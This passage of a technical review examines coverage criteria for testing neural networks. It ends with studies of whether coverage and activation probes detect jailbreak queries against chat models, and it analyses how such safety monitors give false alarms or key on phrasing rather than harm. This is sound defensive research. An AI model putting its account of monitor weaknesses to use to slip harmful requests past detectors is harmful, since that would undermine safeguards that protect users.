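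Other researchers start from lists of human work. *How Well Does Agent Development Reflect Real-World Work?* (2026) maps 72,342 tasks for AI agents to 1,016 occupations. *Meta-Benchmarks for Financial-Services LLM Evaluation* (2026) assigns 452 public benchmarks to the 41 general work activities in O\*NET, the US occupational database, and finds that they cover 24, leaving out 17 physical and managerial activities. But some of the 24 are covered only nominally. The 21 benchmarks listed under "Assisting and Caring for Others" include several versions of MMLU, a multiple-choice exam on academic subjects, and a translation benchmark.

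The sparse autoencoders described earlier offer a finer list, and *Uncovering Competency Gaps in Large Language Models and Their Benchmarks* shows how testers might use one when a model is closed. Ten benchmarks together missed only 314 concepts, about 1% of those in a Llama model's autoencoder, but nine of the ten missed at least 30% each. One concept missing from all ten was explaining why the assistant needs more information. The researchers repeated the analysis with Gemma 2's autoencoder and found similar themes, though not the same individual concepts. A tester could therefore run a benchmark's texts through an open model to look for gaps. The result would depend on which concepts the open model represents, and the closed model may represent the same texts differently.

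### Different inputs, same behaviour

Two inputs that look different may exercise the same behaviour. A model that counts positive and negative words treats hotel and film reviews alike, so adding hotel reviews to a suite of film reviews would increase topic coverage without testing anything new. Input coverage can't reveal this, because it is the same for every model. Inputs in the same category can also exercise different behaviours, as when Microsoft's system responded very differently to two tests in the same CheckList cell.

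Scores provide some evidence about behaviour without access to activations. Wang (2026), in *The Evaluation Blind Spot*, calculates how many independent directions a set of $k$ benchmarks measures. If $\lambda_1,\dots,\lambda_k$ are the eigenvalues of the correlation matrix of their scores across models, the effective number is

$$d_{\text{eff}}=\frac{k^2}{\sum_i\lambda_i^2}$$

The effective number of benchmarks in a set of $k$ equals 1 if they are all perfectly correlated and $k$ if they are uncorrelated. Among the better half of the models on three leaderboards, sets of 6 to 12 benchmarks had effective numbers between 2.9 and 4.8. A more varied set of 31 reached only 7.1. Many benchmarks with different subjects therefore rank models in much the same way. They may still test different things, because developers tend to improve many abilities at once, and correlated scores do not rule out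 separate errors.

With agents, testers can also observe actions. *Skill Coverage* (2026) takes the written instructions an agent receives for a kind of task and checks which of the behaviours they describe appear in the record of its actions. The method works with closed models, including GPT-5.5 and Claude Opus 4.7, and counts behaviour that a test produced.

Two studies compare input measures directly with neuron coverage, both on images. Aghababaeyan and colleagues measured the diversity of a suite by passing its images through a separate, ready-made network and collecting the resulting feature vectors in a matrix $V$, with one row per image. Geometric diversity is

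$$G(S)=\det(VV^\top)$$

For two images with feature vectors (1, 0) and (0, 1), it equals 1. It falls to 0.36 if the second vector is (0.8, 0.6), which is closer to the first, and to 0 if the images are identical.

Across four datasets and five models, test suites with higher geometric diversity tended to reveal more faults, while neuron-based coverage did not correlate with faults. The researchers counted each group of similar misclassified images as one fault. This is sensible, but it somewhat favours diversity because both the diversity score and the grouping depend on image features. Dola and colleagues likewise found that their input measure rose with the number of failing tests in a suite, and that it was more sensitive than neuron-based criteria to differences between suites.

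## Does higher coverage mean better tests of a language model?

One test suite can be better than another because it exposes more errors or because its inputs are more varied, and coverage might correlate with only one of these. Coverage might also help a search find failures even if it is a poor measure of a finished suite's quality. Researchers first debated these questions for image models, and the main study of transformers reuses several of their experiments.

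### The dispute over image models

Harel-Canada, Wang and colleagues (2020), in *Is Neuron Coverage a Meaningful Measure for Testing Deep Neural Networks?*, generated 2,095 test suites of 100 images each for six classifiers and two steering networks. They took two standard methods of making adversarial examples, added a reward for activating more neurons, and varied its weight so that the suites differed in neuron coverage. If coverage makes a suite better, the suites with higher coverage should have fooled the models more often. The correlation between coverage and how often a suite fooled the model was strong and positive in only two of 64 combinations of model, method and threshold, and negative in 33.

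The case against coverage is weaker than these counts suggest. Harel-Canada and colleagues call a correlation strong only if it is at least 0.7, which excludes five of the eight correlations for one classifier that lay between 0.5 and 0.6. The attacks also succeeded 65% of the time on average without the reward for coverage, but only 35% of the time when that reward had its highest weight. A search with two aims will usually do worse on each, so the method itself may have produced part of the negative link.

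In another experiment, Harel-Canada and colleagues started with 30 images of each digit and altered them to raise neuron coverage by about 40%. The model then classified 45% of the altered images as 8s, the digit whose original images tended to activate the most neurons. The alterations had raised coverage by making the model mistake other digits for 8s, which left the test suite less varied. The researchers warn against making neuron coverage the goal of test generation, though they don't call it useless.

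Other studies of image models also questioned whether coverage helps find faults. *Structural Coverage Criteria for Neural Networks Could Be Misleading* (2019) argued from preliminary experiments that adversarial examples occur throughout the space that coverage criteria finely divide. If so, a search for adversarial examples would find errors whatever its coverage, and earlier studies may have wrongly credited coverage for the errors they found. *Revisiting Neuron Coverage Metrics and Quality of Deep Neural Networks* (Yang, Shi and colleagues, 2022) set out to replicate a study by Yan and colleagues, in which a coverage-driven method was worse than a gradient-based one both at uncovering defects and at making models more robust. The diversity study by Aghababaeyan and colleagues, described in the previous section, also found no consistent link between coverage and faults.

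Yuan and colleagues concluded that testers needed a better criterion and proposed NLC, the covariance measure described at the start. In one experiment on text, they trained an LSTM on film reviews and compared its 17,500 test reviews with two artificial suites, made by shuffling the words of just 100 reviews. One suite was the same size as the real test set and the other was ten times as large. The largest suite scored highest on most of the older measures, so their scores reflected quantity. On NLC, the real reviews scored 1,280, the large artificial suite 133 and the small one 11.

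NLC also did well as a guide for altering images. On CIFAR-10, a set of small photographs in ten classes, 8,716 of the 10,000 images from the NLC-guided search were failures, compared with 4,730 of 10,000 from a random search. The random search had no limit on how far it could change an image, which should have helped it. However, the guided search could try up to 50 alterations of a seed to find one that raised coverage, while the random search accepted the first. The guided search may therefore have run the model far more often to produce the same number of images.

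### A coverage measure that can fall

Kim and colleagues deny that NLC is a coverage measure in the usual sense, partly because it can fall as tests are added, as mentioned at the start. For example, if a neuron's activations on the first two tests are 0 and 2, their variance is 1, and a third test with an activation of 1 lowers the variance to 2/3.

In general, suppose that $n$ activations have mean $\mu$ and variance $\sigma^2$, and that a new test produces the activation $x$. The new variance is

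$$\sigma_{\text{new}}^2=\frac{n}{n+1}\,\sigma^2+\frac{n}{(n+1)^2}\,(x-\mu)^2$$

which is lower than the old one exactly when

$$(x-\mu)^2<\frac{n+1}{n}\,\sigma^2$$

Ren and colleagues print this condition with the fraction upside down. In the small example, adding a second test with an activation of 2 lowers the variance from 1 to 8/9, although by the printed condition it should not fall. With thousands of tests, the fraction is so close to 1 that the error makes no practical difference.

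Such falls are not rare. If a neuron's activations follow a bell curve, about two-thirds of further tests land close enough to the mean to lower the variance of those activations. When testers update NLC only if it rises, the result depends on the order of the tests. Kim and colleagues also measured this effect, by shuffling the same test images 20 times. On CIFAR-10, the lowest value was at most 4.2% below the highest. On ImageNet, a much larger photo collection, the gap reached 10.4% for one network. A tester who found a 5% difference between two suites could not be sure that it came from the images rather than their order.

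They also found that the last layer contributed more than 89% of the total in every network they examined. NLC adds up all the layers, but in these networks it mostly measured how widely the final outputs spread. This may partly explain why it responds so well to a wider range of classes.

Adding up covariances also loses information about which neurons vary together. Kim and colleagues give an example with three neurons, each with a variance of 4. In the first case, neurons 1 and 2 have a covariance of 1, as do neurons 2 and 3. In the second case, neurons 1 and 3 have a covariance of 2, and neuron 2 varies independently. The absolute values of the entries in each covariance matrix add up to 16, so NLC is the same in both cases. The determinant, which reflects the volume that the activations fill, is 56 in the first case and 48 in the second.

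Kim and colleagues prefer the determinant for this reason, though they accept that it would not fix NLC's other problems. The determinant would also be awkward for a transformer, because it is zero whenever the suite has no more tests than the layer has neurons. For a BERT layer with 768 outputs, every suite of up to 768 texts would score zero.

Kim and colleagues also object more broadly to how researchers judge coverage measures. Yuan and colleagues expected a good measure to score adversarial images higher than ordinary ones, because adversarial images expose more errors. But in ordinary software, a single test that crashes the program may execute far fewer lines than a large suite that passes. Kim and colleagues would rather plant faults in a model and check which suites detect them. They tried this with 101 faulty versions of an image classifier. The ordinary test images detected 44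 of the faults, and a set of images with adversarial changes too weak to alter the original model's predictions detected 46. The difference is too small to say which set is better, but the results show that adversarial changes can make useful tests even when they cause no errors in the original model.

### Seven criteria on six language models

Ren and colleagues ran the first broad test of these criteria on transformers, using six models. Three were encoder-only models, which read a whole text at once (BERT, RoBERTa and ALBERT). Two were decoder-only models, which write from left to right (GPT-2 and a 7-billion-parameter Llama). The sixth, T5, was an encoder-decoder model, which has separate parts for reading and writing. Four of the six tasks were classification tasks: sorting news articles by topic, judging the sentiment of film reviews, detecting duplicate questions and natural language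 inference. The other two were translation and summarisation.

Six of the seven criteria are familiar: neuron coverage, k-multisection coverage, boundary coverage, strong-activation coverage, plain NLC, and the version of NLC that never decreases. Ren and colleagues used three thresholds for neuron coverage and three numbers of sections for k-multisection coverage, so the seven criteria have 11 settings.

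The seventh is causality-aware coverage, a criterion from 2023 that counts connections instead of neurons. It treats the network as a graph in which every connection between neurons in neighbouring layers is an edge. A statistical procedure then tries to infer these edges from the activations that the test suite produces. If $E$ is the set of real edges and $\hat E_T$ the set that the procedure infers from suite $T$, then

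$$\mathrm{CC}(T)=\frac{|E\cap\hat E_T|}{|E|}$$

To decide whether neuron $x$ influences neuron $y$ in the next layer, the procedure has to separate the effect of $x$ from that of the other neurons $v_1,\dots,v_k$ that feed into $y$. It weakens each of them according to how strongly it varies with $x$:

$$\alpha_i=\frac{|\mathrm{cov}(v_i,x)|}{\sum_j|\mathrm{cov}(v_j,x)|},\qquad v_i'=(1-\alpha_i)\,v_i$$

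It then recalculates $y$ from $x$ and the weakened values, and counts the edge as covered if the result still depends on $x$. For example, if $y$ has two other inputs, whose covariances with $x$ are 0.3 and −0.1, then $\alpha_1$ is 0.75 and $\alpha_2$ is 0.25, so the first input keeps a quarter of its value and the second keeps three-quarters.

If $x$ hardly changes across a test suite, the procedure has no effect to detect, so covering an edge requires inputs that make its effect visible. To keep the calculation manageable, Ren and colleagues applied the criterion to only three layers. On the classification tasks, 5,000 ordinary texts covered just 1.7% of the edges in Llama 2 and 2.7% in BERT. The result of a statistical test can also change as data accumulate, so coverage could fall as inputs are added.

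### Errors or merely new inputs

To test whether coverage responds to errors, Ren and colleagues started with 5,000 texts that a model classified correctly, with equal numbers from each class. They used three attack programs to alter the texts until the model changed its answer. DeepWordBug changes characters, TextFooler replaces words and TextBugger does both. Adding the altered texts to the originals raised boundary coverage in Llama 2 from 45.0% to between 61.6% and 67.5%, depending on the attack.

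As in the earlier image and speech experiments, part of this rise may come from the larger test suite. The altered texts also contain typos and odd word choices that the original texts lack, so coverage might have risen just as much even if the model had got every altered text right.

Ren and colleagues tested this with a control. They made similar character and word changes to the same 5,000 texts, but kept only the versions that didn't change the model's answer. If coverage responds to errors, the adversarial texts should raise it clearly more than these harmless versions do. The table shows the rise in coverage in percentage points, averaged over the models of each kind.

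| Criterion | Decoder-only, noise | Decoder-only, adversarial | Encoder-only, noise | Encoder-only, adversarial | Encoder-decoder, noise | Encoder-decoder, adversarial |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Neuron coverage, $t=0.75$ | 1.9 | 4.1 | 2.4 | 2.6 | 2.8 | 3.0 |
| k-multisection, $k=100$ | 3.8 | 4.2 | 2.8 | 2.9 | 4.2 | 4.4 |
| Boundary | 21.6 | 22.1 | 19.3 | 19.8 | 20.8 | 19.9 |
| Strong activation | 21.8 | 22.6 | 19.4 | 20.1 | 20.6 | 20.9 |
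| Causality-aware | 0.1 | 0.6 | 0.7 | 1.0 | 0.5 | 0.6 |

Almost all of the rise in coverage comes from the novelty of the added texts. In decoder-only models, boundary coverage rose by 0.221 with adversarial texts and by 0.216 with noise, so a tester who saw a rise of about 0.22 could not tell whether the new texts contained 5,000 errors or none.

Across all 11 settings and three kinds of model, adversarial texts raised the coverage measures by an average of 0.23 percentage points more than noise did. (The paper's text gives this difference as 0.28 in one place and 0.32 in others, but its table supports only 0.23.) The total increase from noise was 95% as large as the total increase from adversarial texts.

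The small difference is probably not due to chance. Ren and colleagues repeated the comparison on five subsamples and found a statistically significant advantage for adversarial texts in 16 of the 26 cases they could test. They could not test another seven because coverage had no room to rise. Neither version of NLC showed a significant difference for any kind of model. Even a consistent gap of half a point is of little use, though, when harmless changes alone move coverage by more than 20 points.

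Neuron coverage at the highest threshold is the most promising exception. In decoder-only models, it rose more than twice as much with adversarial texts as with noise. The gap was only 0.2 points for the other kinds of model, so the result may be peculiar to the two decoder-only models tested, but it is worth checking on newer models.

Even the remaining gap may not come from the errors. The researchers matched the kind of change, character or word, but did not report checking whether both sets had the same number of changed words. An attack keeps changing a text until the model's answer changes, so its texts may differ more from the originals. The researchers also counted every changed answer as an error. The human checks described earlier showed that altering a text often changes the right answer too, so some of these "errors" may be correct answers to the altered text.

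The planted-fault experiment by Kim and colleagues suggests a more favourable view of coverage, in which harmless changes have some value as tests and should therefore raise it. This would support using coverage to measure how widely a suite exercises the model, but testers still could not use it to predict how many errors the suite contains.

### Variety and class balance

Coverage was a much better measure of how varied a suite was. Ren and colleagues used Yuan and colleagues' design to compare the original 5,000 texts with two suites made of slightly altered copies of a small sample, one with 5,000 texts and one larger. The paper describes the sample as a tenth of the texts in one place and as 100 texts in another. They expected the original suite to have the highest coverage and the smaller suite of copies to have the lowest.

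The class-balance comparison used three test suites: 2,500 texts from one class, 5,000 texts from the same class, and 5,000 texts split evenly between two classes. Coverage should rise in that order. The table shows how often each criterion ranked all three suites as expected.

| Criterion | Variety | Class balance |
|---|---|---|
| Neuron coverage, three thresholds | 11 of 15 | 7 of 9 |
| k-multisection, three numbers of sections | 14 of 15 | 9 of 9 |
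| Boundary | 5 of 5 | 3 of 3 |
| Strong activation | 5 of 5 | 3 of 3 |
| NLC, plain | 1 of 5 | 3 of 3 |
| NLC, updated only when it rises | 2 of 5 | 2 of 3 |
| Causality-aware | 5 of 5 | 3 of 3 |
| All | 43 of 55 | 30 of 33 |

Ren and colleagues report that variety was correct in 44 of 56 comparisons, but their tables contain only 55. They also marked one of the 44 as correct by mistake, since the larger suite of copies scored 0.481, higher than the original suite's 0.479. Each comparison ranks three suites, which have six possible orders, so guessing would get about nine of the 55 right.

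Most of the failures for neuron coverage came from low thresholds. At a threshold of 0.25, every suite covered 100% of BERT's neurons, so the measure could not distinguish them. At 0.75, the original suite covered 83% and the two suites of copies covered 75% and 66%.

NLC's poor result for variety is misleading. In all five comparisons, plain NLC gave the original suite a much higher score than either suite of copies. It failed four of them only because it ranked the larger suite of copies below the smaller one. Both contain near-copies of the same small sample, so it is not obvious that the larger one should score higher. The most informative comparison is between the original suite and the larger suite of copies, because the original is more varied but smaller. The original suite scored higher in 51 of 55 cases.

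This result is much better than the one from the same kind of criteria in the earlier LSTM experiment, where most of them scored the largest suite highest. One difference that could explain this is that Yuan and colleagues measured how much each suite added to the coverage the training data had already achieved, and ordinary test reviews have little to add. Their larger suite was also ten times the size of the real one, whereas Ren and colleagues do not give the size of theirs. With enough copies, quantity may outweigh variety again, so testers should compare coverage only between suites of about the same size.

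Kim and colleagues dispute the expected order itself. They compared histograms of neuron activations on CIFAR-10 and found that the histogram for noisy copies of 100 random images was very close to that of the full test set. The distance was about 200 times as large when all 100 images came from a single cluster of similar ones. Near-copies of a well-chosen sample can therefore produce activations almost as varied as those from the full set. However, an averaged histogram does not show which neurons were active together, so two test suites can have matching histograms and still test different things. For text, the expected order seems reasonable for most purposes. Five thousand different news articles include more topics than a few hundred articles with added typos, although the typos may better test how a model handles careless writing.

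The evidence on class balance is just as consistent, but it comes from an easier test that compared only one class with two. Doubling the number of texts from one class raised boundary coverage in Llama 2 from 31.3% to 32.7%, while replacing half of them with texts from a second class raised it to 45.0%. Coverage therefore responds to a new class, but the experiment does not show whether it would detect an imbalance between two classes, such as 90% of the texts in one and 10% in the other.

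In 29 of 33 cases, the two-class suite has the same average score, to three decimal places, as the original suite, which contained every class. This is expected for sentiment and duplicate questions, which have only two classes, but not for the news task, which has four, or natural language inference, which has three. Either the additional classes added almost nothing to the score or both experiments used the same suites.

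Ren and colleagues suggest that coverage could help developers choose which texts to label or train on when they cannot use them all. The results fit this use better than they fit using coverage to look for errors. But a developer can check class balance more easily by counting the model's predicted labels, and can use the input measures described in the previous section to compare how varied the texts are. Ren and colleagues did not compare coverage with either method, so it is unclear whether examining the model's internals adds anything.

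Model size made little difference to these results. Coverage ranked the suites correctly slightly less often on BERT, which has 110 million parameters, than on T5 and Llama, mainly because BERT's neuron coverage was already close to 100%. The largest model had 7 billion parameters, so the results give no direct evidence about much larger ones.

### Does coverage help a search?

In their last experiment, Ren and colleagues used coverage to guide a search for failures. They generated 10,000 altered texts from 1,000 originals with their usual operators (synonyms, changes of tense and repetition). The guided search set aside any altered text that changed the model's answer, and kept others as new seeds if they raised coverage. For translation and summarisation, they measured how much the altered texts lowered BLEU, a score for how closely the output matches a reference text.

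| Search | Failures in 10,000 texts | Fall in BLEU |
|---|---|---|
| Random alteration | 1,589 | 7.11% |
| Guided by neuron coverage | 1,604 | 7.56% |
| Guided by boundary coverage | 1,815 | 7.94% |
| Guided by strong-activation coverage | 1,801 | 7.61% |
| Guided by all three | 2,045 | 10.65% |

Neuron coverage added only 15 failures in 10,000 texts, a difference well within what chance would produce. The other two criteria each added more than 200, and the three together found 29% more failures than random alteration.

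Boundary coverage was nearly useless for guiding searches on images. In Yuan and colleagues' CIFAR-10 experiment, a search guided by it kept only ten images, eight of which were failures. It gave much more guidance on text, because activations easily left the ranges recorded on the training data.

Ren and colleagues found that coverage barely separates errors from noise, yet it still helps a search. They argue that coverage slightly favors error-prone texts and that the search amplifies this preference, because each round discards alterations that produce no new activity and builds on the rest. This is possible in principle. If every round made the surviving texts 5% more likely to lead to a failure, ten rounds would make them 63% more likely.

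For this to happen, though, the altered copies of a text that raised coverage must also be close to an error, and the search must run for many rounds. The experiment generated an average of ten texts per original seed, which leaves little room for long chains of altered copies. The researchers also didn't track whether later generations failed more often than earlier ones, which would have tested the explanation directly.

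A simpler explanation is that the guided search changes texts more. Ren and colleagues describe the random baseline as altering the initial texts, while the guided search alters texts it has already altered. Two or three rounds of synonyms and repetitions are more likely than one to change the model's answer, but they are also more likely to change which answer is correct. The fall in BLEU has the same weakness as evidence, because the reference translation still belongs to the original sentence. The score therefore also falls when the model correctly translates a sentence whose meaning has changed.

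This could also explain why three criteria work better than one. The combined search keeps a text if any of the three rises, so it should keep more altered texts and build more changes on top of one another. Ren and colleagues instead attribute the improvement to the criteria capturing different aspects of the model's behaviour, but that cannot be true of strong-activation coverage and boundary coverage. Whenever strong-activation coverage rises, some neuron has exceeded its training range for the first time, and boundary coverage counts that neuron too, so adding strong-activation coverage to a search that already uses boundary coverage cannot change which texts it keeps.

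The step from 1,815 failures to 2,045 must then come from neuron coverage, which added only 15 failures by itself, or from differences between runs. The researchers report a single count for each search and no measure of how much it would vary between runs, so it is hard to know how much of the smaller advantage of the single criteria is real.

Ren and colleagues report times of 97 seconds for neuron coverage and 265 seconds for all three criteria but none for random alteration, so the methods can't be compared over equal time. If these times cover the whole search, the search guided by neuron coverage found more than 16 failures a second and the one guided by all three criteria found about eight. A random search does the same work as the neuron-coverage search except for measuring coverage, so it should then also find at least 16 a second, about twice the rate of the search using all three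 criteria. If the times cover only the work added by guidance, using all three criteria is worth the extra time only when the rest of the search takes more than about 15 minutes.

The LeCov experiments are stronger evidence that guidance helps, because their random search also kept altered prompts and built on them, though it may have kept fewer than the guided search. The results for recurrent networks described earlier are also a reason for caution, because the suites with the highest coverage did not have the most failures.

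A fair test would give a random search the same computing time as the guided search and have it keep the same number of altered texts, chosen at random. People would then check a sample of the failures from both searches. If the guided search still found more real errors, that would support the claim that weak signals add up.

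## Does coverage separate harmful requests from ordinary ones?

A classifier fails when it gives the wrong label, but most requests to a chat model have many acceptable replies, so testers can't check a reply against a single correct answer. In a study posted in 2024 and revised in 2025, Zhou and colleagues count a harmful reply as a fault. Developers train chat models to refuse requests for help with crime or abuse, and attack queries (often called jailbreaks) are written to get around that training. A paraphrase of an ordinary query counts as a redundant test because it should lead to much the same reply. Under a good criterion, coverage should therefore rise clearly when testers add attack queries to a suite and barely change when they add paraphrases.

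### Attack queries and paraphrases

The researchers started with 1,500 ordinary queries and added either 500 paraphrases written by GPT-4, 500 harmful requests that a safety-trained model should refuse, or 500 attack queries. They tested two models without safety training, OPT-125M and Pythia-12B, as well as the 7-billion-parameter Llama 2 and the 27-billion-parameter Gemma 2. The table shows how much coverage of the attention layers grew under each criterion, averaged over the four models.

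| Criterion | Paraphrases | Refused requests | Attack queries |
|---|---|---|---|
| Neuron coverage | 3.2% | 6.2% | 15.2% |
| Top-k coverage, $k=10$ | 7.5% | 11.3% | 17.4% |
| Top-k patterns, $k=1$ | 33.0% | 24.6% | 33.0% |
| TensorFuzz regions | 24.1% | 23.3% | 45.9% |
| NLC | 2.8% | 1.7% | 44.0% |

These are relative increases. In Llama 2, for example, attack queries raised neuron coverage by 18.9%, from 51% to about 61% of the neurons.

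A top-k pattern with $k=1$ records which neuron ranks highest in each layer. Almost every query produces a new pattern, so 500 more queries add about 500 patterns to the original 1,500, regardless of their content. The refused requests added only about 370, probably because some appeared more than once in the set. If so, the other figures for refused requests are also a little too low.

NLC's average is high mainly because attack queries more than doubled NLC in OPT-125M. In Llama 2, they raised it by only 5%. Zhou and colleagues prefer neuron coverage and top-k coverage because these behaved more consistently across the models.

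This experiment also controlled for the size of the test suite, which several of the experiments described earlier did not. When attack queries replaced 500 of the ordinary queries instead of being added to them, neuron coverage was still 10.7% higher on average.

### Layers and tokens

In the feed-forward layers, neuron coverage grew by only 3.0% with attack queries and 0.9% with paraphrases. Pythia had little room for growth because the ordinary queries had already covered 93% of these neurons. But in OPT and Gemma they had covered only about half, so saturation can't fully explain the small increases. Zhou and colleagues suggest that attention layers respond more because they combine information from the whole query. In Llama 2, however, top-k coverage separated attack queries from paraphrases better in the feed-forward layers than in the attention layers.

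Neuron coverage separated harmful queries from ordinary ones best in a continuous run of blocks in each model: 1 to 8 of OPT's 12, 5 to 21 of Llama's 32, 23 to 33 of Pythia's 36 and 5 to 30 of Gemma's 46. The researchers conclude that intermediate layers matter most, although Pythia's run is close to the output. The fixed threshold may explain part of this pattern, because it may be too high to be informative in the first blocks and too low in the last. Top-k coverage has no such threshold, and it varied much less between blocks.

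The last token of the prompt was the best place to measure coverage, because the gap between attack queries and paraphrases shrank once the larger models began to reply. Coverage therefore reflects something about the request before the model generates any harmful text.

### Neuron counts as a detector

Probes, which are classifiers that read a model's activations, are attractive as safety monitors because they reuse numbers the model already computes (*Building Production-Ready Probes For Gemini*, 2026). Zhou and colleagues built a simple probe that counts the active attention neurons in each block and passes the counts to a small neural network, which labels the query as ordinary or as an attack. For OPT-125M, that network's input is only 12 numbers per query.

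After training on 2,500 queries of each kind, the detector was right 93.6% of the time on average across OPT, Llama 2 and Pythia. The researchers did not try it on Gemma. None of the methods they compared it with averaged more than 77% on any model. A filter that looks for improbable text averaged less than 50%, because it missed most attack queries written in fluent language. The neuron counts must therefore reflect more than how improbable the text is.

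The 93.6% is an average over six equally weighted test sets. Four of them contain only attack queries, so a detector that flagged everything would score 67%. The false alarms are more informative. The detector wrongly flagged 3.0% to 5.4% of ordinary queries from the collection it had trained on. On TruthfulQA, whose questions are also harmless but come from a different source, it wrongly flagged 4.5% of questions for OPT, 8.6% for Llama 2 and 17.9% for Pythia.

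Even a low false-positive rate produces many false alarms when attacks are rare. Suppose 100 of every 100,000 requests are attacks. At the rates measured on its main test sets, the Llama 2 detector would catch 97 of them and wrongly flag about 4,400 ordinary requests, so only about 2% of its alarms would be genuine.

The false-alarm rate may also be higher in real use. Tehabsim, Al-Housani and colleagues (2026), in *Beyond AUROC*, tested four other detectors that use a model's internal state, along with a filter for improbable text, on four models. They set each detector's threshold to flag 5% of harmless prompts from a curated collection. On prompts from real users, the rate exceeded 5% in 19 of the 20 combinations of detector and model. When they set the thresholds on real prompts and allowed false alarms on only 1%, no internal detector caught more than 42% of attacks, averaged over 12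 kinds. On one model, a detector with an average AUC of 0.96 caught only 17% at this setting, so a detector can have a high AUC and still perform poorly at the false-alarm rates a busy service could tolerate. Zhou and colleagues also took their ordinary training queries from a curated collection, so their detector may have the same problem.

### Harmful content or unusual wording?

Neuron coverage clearly rises with attack queries, but these differ from ordinary queries in at least two ways, since they ask for something harmful and are worded unusually. Zhou and colleagues mainly attribute the rise to the harmful request. They think safety-trained models have neurons that help them refuse, and that attack queries bypass these and activate others linked to harmful behaviour.

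The results for models without safety training are hard to reconcile with this. Pythia was never trained to refuse, yet attack queries raised its neuron coverage by 24.1%, more than in any other model. Zhou and colleagues suggest that harmful knowledge may have its own neurons even without safety training. But plain harmful requests should activate those neurons too, and they raised Pythia's coverage by only 7.5%. The researchers acknowledge that the gap may come from the attack queries' unusual wording or from more varied replies. Varied replies can't explain these figures, because the researchers measured coverage before the model wrote anything.

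The equal-sized suites separate the effects of content and wording more clearly. The next table shows how neuron coverage in the attention layers changed when the researchers replaced 500 of the 1,500 ordinary queries.

| | Plain wording | Attack wording |
|---|---|---|
| **Harmless content** | 0% (the original suite) | Not measured |
| **Harmful content** | −0.1% | +10.7% |

On average, 500 plain harmful requests added about as much coverage as the 500 ordinary queries they replaced, even though some of the harmful requests were probably repeats. Harmful content by itself therefore seems to have little effect on neuron coverage. That leaves the attack wording, or the model's different response to it, as the explanation for the effect of attack prompts on coverage.

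To fill the empty cell, testers could put harmless requests into the same wording as the attack queries, match their length, and measure coverage again. This would do much to decide between these explanations. If coverage also rose by about 10%, it would be responding to the wording. If it hardly changed, the combination of harmful content and attack wording would matter, as Zhou and colleagues' explanation requires. Comparing attack queries that the model answered with similar ones that it refused would also help, since only the answered ones expose a fault. Ren and colleagues applied the same logic in their noise control, where harmless changes accounted for almost all of the rise in coverage.

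Nobody appears to have run this control on coverage, but Wang, Wei and colleagues (2025), in *False Sense of Security*, ran a similar one on probes, which are classifiers they trained to separate harmful from ordinary requests using the model's internal state at the last token. GPT-4o then replaced the harmful content of each request with something harmless but kept the sentence structure, so a question about making a bomb became one about making bread. The probes recognised at least 98% of the original harmful requests, but they also flagged 63% to 92% of the harmless versions. When GPT-4o reworded the harmless versions, the probes correctly passed 83% to 100% of them, so they had mostly learned how harmful requests in these datasets are phrased.

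Individual words also caused errors. The classifiers flagged 40% to 80% of harmless prompts that contained alarming vocabulary, such as a question about how to "kill" a Python process. The results were similar for models without safety training, which fits the pattern in Pythia. Yet the safety-trained models were right at least 96% of the time when the researchers asked them whether a request was harmful. These models can evidently recognise harm, but the classifiers relied on easier clues.

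Other probes have done better. *Harmful Intent as a Geometrically Recoverable Feature of LLM Residual Streams* (2026) finds a single direction in the internal state that separates harmful from harmless prompts in each of 12 models, including some whose refusal behaviour had been removed. The direction also works on three harm benchmarks left out of the training data. However, the study did not test attack queries, and a direction that separates two collections of prompts may still reflect their style.

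*The Entanglement Wall* (2026) controls for topic and phrasing by pairing harmful requests with similarly framed harmless ones on the same topic. The harmful request can score higher than its partner, but scores overlap so much across pairs that lowering the threshold to catch more harmful requests also blocks more harmless ones. Internal states therefore probably carry some information about harm, but a detector has to separate it from topic and phrasing. Neuron coverage does not separate them because it counts every neuron alike.

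### Coverage of safety-related directions

Wei, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *RACA*, tried to build a coverage measure that ignores ordinary requests. They have since renamed the method RACC, the name used earlier. It tracks 64 directions in the model's internal space, which the researchers find from about 100 harmful prompts, called the calibration set. If $h(x)$ is the internal state for prompt $x$, $\mu$ the average state over the calibration set and $v_j$ the $j$-th direction, the activation of that direction is

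$$f_j(x)=v_j^\top\bigl(h(x)-\mu\bigr)$$

RACC then applies six criteria. The first three are neuron coverage, top-k coverage and k-multisection coverage, applied to directions instead of neurons. The fourth sorts the calibration prompts into 32 clusters and measures how many of them the test suite reaches. The fifth counts pairs of directions that a single prompt activates. The sixth measures the share of test prompts that lie far from every cluster.

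To test RACC, the researchers reversed Zhou and colleagues' design, starting with a suite of harmful requests from either the SorryBench or OR-Bench benchmark and then adding various prompts. The table compares the average growth of the six RACC criteria with that of the five criteria Zhou and colleagues tested, across three models with about 7 billion parameters each.

| Prompts added | RACC, SorryBench | Neuron criteria, SorryBench | RACC, OR-Bench | Neuron criteria, OR-Bench |
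|---|---|---|---|---|
| More harmful requests | 5.8% | 8.8% | 11.0% | 7.9% |
| Harmful requests that the model answered | 7.7% | 9.6% | 17.9% | 12.9% |
| Paraphrases | 1.7% | 7.8% | 6.7% | 21.7% |
| Ordinary requests | 0.8% | 21.6% | 2.7% | 43.3% |

When added to a suite of harmful requests, ordinary requests raised coverage on the neuron criteria far more than further harmful requests did. In Zhou and colleagues' experiment, the suite was ordinary and attack queries stood out. This is strong evidence that such criteria respond to whatever differs from the rest of the suite. That is reasonable for a measure of variety, but it makes a rise in coverage a poor sign that a request is harmful.

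The evidence applies less to neuron coverage, which started at 99% to 100% and could hardly rise. The average rose because of the other four criteria, some of which started very low. On OR-Bench, the original suites produced only about five top-k patterns, so a few more are a huge relative increase. For Llama 2, Zhou and colleagues found 1,500 patterns in the attention layers from 1,500 queries, so the two groups must have computed this criterion very differently.

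Ordinary requests added little to RACC coverage, as intended. Wei and colleagues also ranked pools in which half the prompts were useful harmful tests and the rest were paraphrases or ordinary requests. On SorryBench, useful tests made up 70% of the top half when the ranking used all six RACC criteria, compared with 25% when it used the neuron criteria. A random order would give about 50%, so the neuron criteria tended to rank paraphrases and ordinary requests above the useful tests.

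RACC's advantage is less clear for requests that expose a fault, meaning harmful requests that the model answered. On OR-Bench, adding these requests raised RACC's coverage about 1.6 times as much as adding other harmful requests did, and the ratio was the same for the neuron criteria. The comparison also favored RACC, because its calibration set came from the same benchmark and consisted mainly of prompts that the model had answered.

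RACC's scores depend heavily on the topics in its calibration set. When the researchers calibrated RACC on two categories of harm and tested it on two others, coverage was 25% lower than for a test suite from the original categories. A suite that explores a new kind of harm may therefore score badly, even though such a suite would be the most useful.

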